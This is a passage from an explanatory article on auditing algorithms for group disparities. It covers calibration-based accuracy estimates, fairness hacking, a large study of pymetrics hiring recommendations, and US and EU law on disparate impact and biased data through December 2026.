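2. Apply the curve to everyone else in the group. If a person's calibrated score is 80% and the model predicts "yes", the prediction has an 80% chance of being right.
3. Average these chances with the known results to estimate the group's accuracy, then compare the groups.

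If 600 people in a group have an 80% chance of a correct prediction and 400 have a 60% chance, the estimated accuracy is 72%. The curves have only three parameters per group, and the method assumes that these parameters are broadly similar across groups, so estimates for a small group can use data from a larger one. The method repeats the calculation with many plausible curves to produce a range of plausible gaps.

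The method substantially reduced errors across the datasets and models tested. The error in the expected gap in accuracy is also provably at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. But the curves are fitted to recorded outcomes, so if managers' ratings are biased against one group, adding thousands of people without ratings will make the wrong estimate more stable.

### How an auditor's choices change the answer

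A confidence interval does not account for the auditor's choices of data, measure and cut-off. Suppose the software in the small audit selects everyone who scores above 50. If 40 people in group A and 6 in group B score above 60, raising the cut-off to 60 changes the selection rates to 40% and 20% and lowers their ratio from 0.8 to 0.5.

The choice of measure can matter as much. If an employer selects 95% of group A and 90% of group B, the selection rates are nearly equal, with a ratio of about 0.95, but the employer rejects applicants in group B twice as often as those in group A (10% versus 5%).

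Broden and colleagues examined the choices a developer makes earlier, when building a model. Across their 900 versions of a model for German job seekers, the type of algorithm explained 31% of the variation in average prediction set size. Whether the developer rescaled the data explained 19%, and the amount of training data explained 18%. Whether the developer left out nationality, sex or age explained less than 1% on its own. They cite earlier work in which the cut-off and the split between training and test data had some of the largest effects on fairness measures.

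"Fairness hacking" means choosing a model or measure because it hides a disparity. A reader given the interval from one favourable version could not tell from it that other versions existed. Auditors can guard against this by setting their measures and cut-offs before they see the results, and by reporting how much the findings vary across reasonable alternatives.

### A hiring tool that passed in aggregate

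The hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues shows how much an audit's result depends on how the auditor groups the data. They analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job recommended people whose play resembled that of at least 50 current employees. The company tried to remove bias from every model.

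Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 53.3% of those from Asian applicants and 52.5% of those from black applicants. The lowest of these rates is 90% of the highest, which easily passes the four-fifths test. But American guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and the researchers did the same for every position where at least 30 applicants from a group had reported their race.

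| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions that failed the test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures include a correction for testing hundreds of positions, some of which would fail by chance. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions failed for black applicants.

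Failures in separate jobs can cancel out in the overall rates, as the coverage gaps among nurses and surgeons did. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its official guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately. Doing so makes samples smaller and intervals wider, so a fair audit may have to report that the results for many positions are uncertain.

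Their own study could not test more than half of the 1,746 positions for black applicants. About 60% of all applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers expect they underestimated the problem.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show whether the labels are biased. The models learned to find people who resemble current employees chosen by the employer. If managers hired or kept people unfairly, resembling those employees is a poor measure of ability to do the job. The study did not test whether the games predict job performance.

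Courts are starting to consider who is responsible for such tools. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has ruled that a software vendor can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law. The article also quotes Sarah Bana, a co-author of the hiring study, who thinks the legal risk still falls on the employer.

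### American law in December 2026

Audits of gaps between groups matter most in disparate-impact claims, which allege unjustified harm from a rule that is neutral on its face. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, confirmed that existing laws apply to automated systems and listed data that "incorporate historical bias" among the possible sources of unlawful discrimination. Federal policy has since moved sharply away from disparate-impact enforcement, starting with Executive Order 14281 in 2025.

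The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on 22 April 2026 amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule takes effect on 21 July, according to congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which reproduces the agency's summary. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency now holds, for the first time, that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act and many state laws still allow such claims, so a legal analysis on Mondaq advises lenders to keep checking for disparate impact.

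Two civil rights and community groups sued over the rule on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents them. NCLC's legal guide mentions a separate challenge in Washington, D.C.

**Employment.** In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction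 records, which are among those most exposed to unequal policing.

A proposal to withdraw the disparate-impact guidelines then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the 1978 selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, but disparate-impact liability under Title VII stayed in place, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the agency also stopped requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics.

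In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general replied in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact remains part of state and federal law. They argue that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes, and they recommend collecting data as one way to make practices fair.

An employer or lender therefore faces less federal enforcement but can still be sued. Statistical evidence will still matter in those cases, even without an official ratio to compare it with. An employer may justify a disparity by showing that the job requires what a test measures. If the proof is that scores predict managers' ratings, label bias in those ratings can make a discriminatory test look justified.

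### European rules on biased data

The EU's AI Act classifies software for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers must also consider what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which comes close to checking whether the recorded outcome matches the intended one.

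The same article allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

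### Does the law allow group-wise calibration?

Calibrating each group separately requires knowing the group membership of past cases and of every new person. American law can restrict both. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions that include home loans, so many lenders cannot even check coverage by group without estimating each applicant's group.

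The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Prediction intervals can have the same effect, although they are not scores. If the employer accepts only people whose interval starts above a fixed value, applicants in the group with wider intervals need higher forecasts, just as white people did in the example of the support programme. A court could well treat this as a different cut-off for each group.

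Developers take less legal risk if they use group membership only to test a model, and then improve the model's data or choose one cut-off for everyone. Some methods for fair prediction sets work this way. European law allows developers to use sensitive data for this testing, but that does not by itself entitle a bank to apply different cut-offs to applicants of different ethnic origins.
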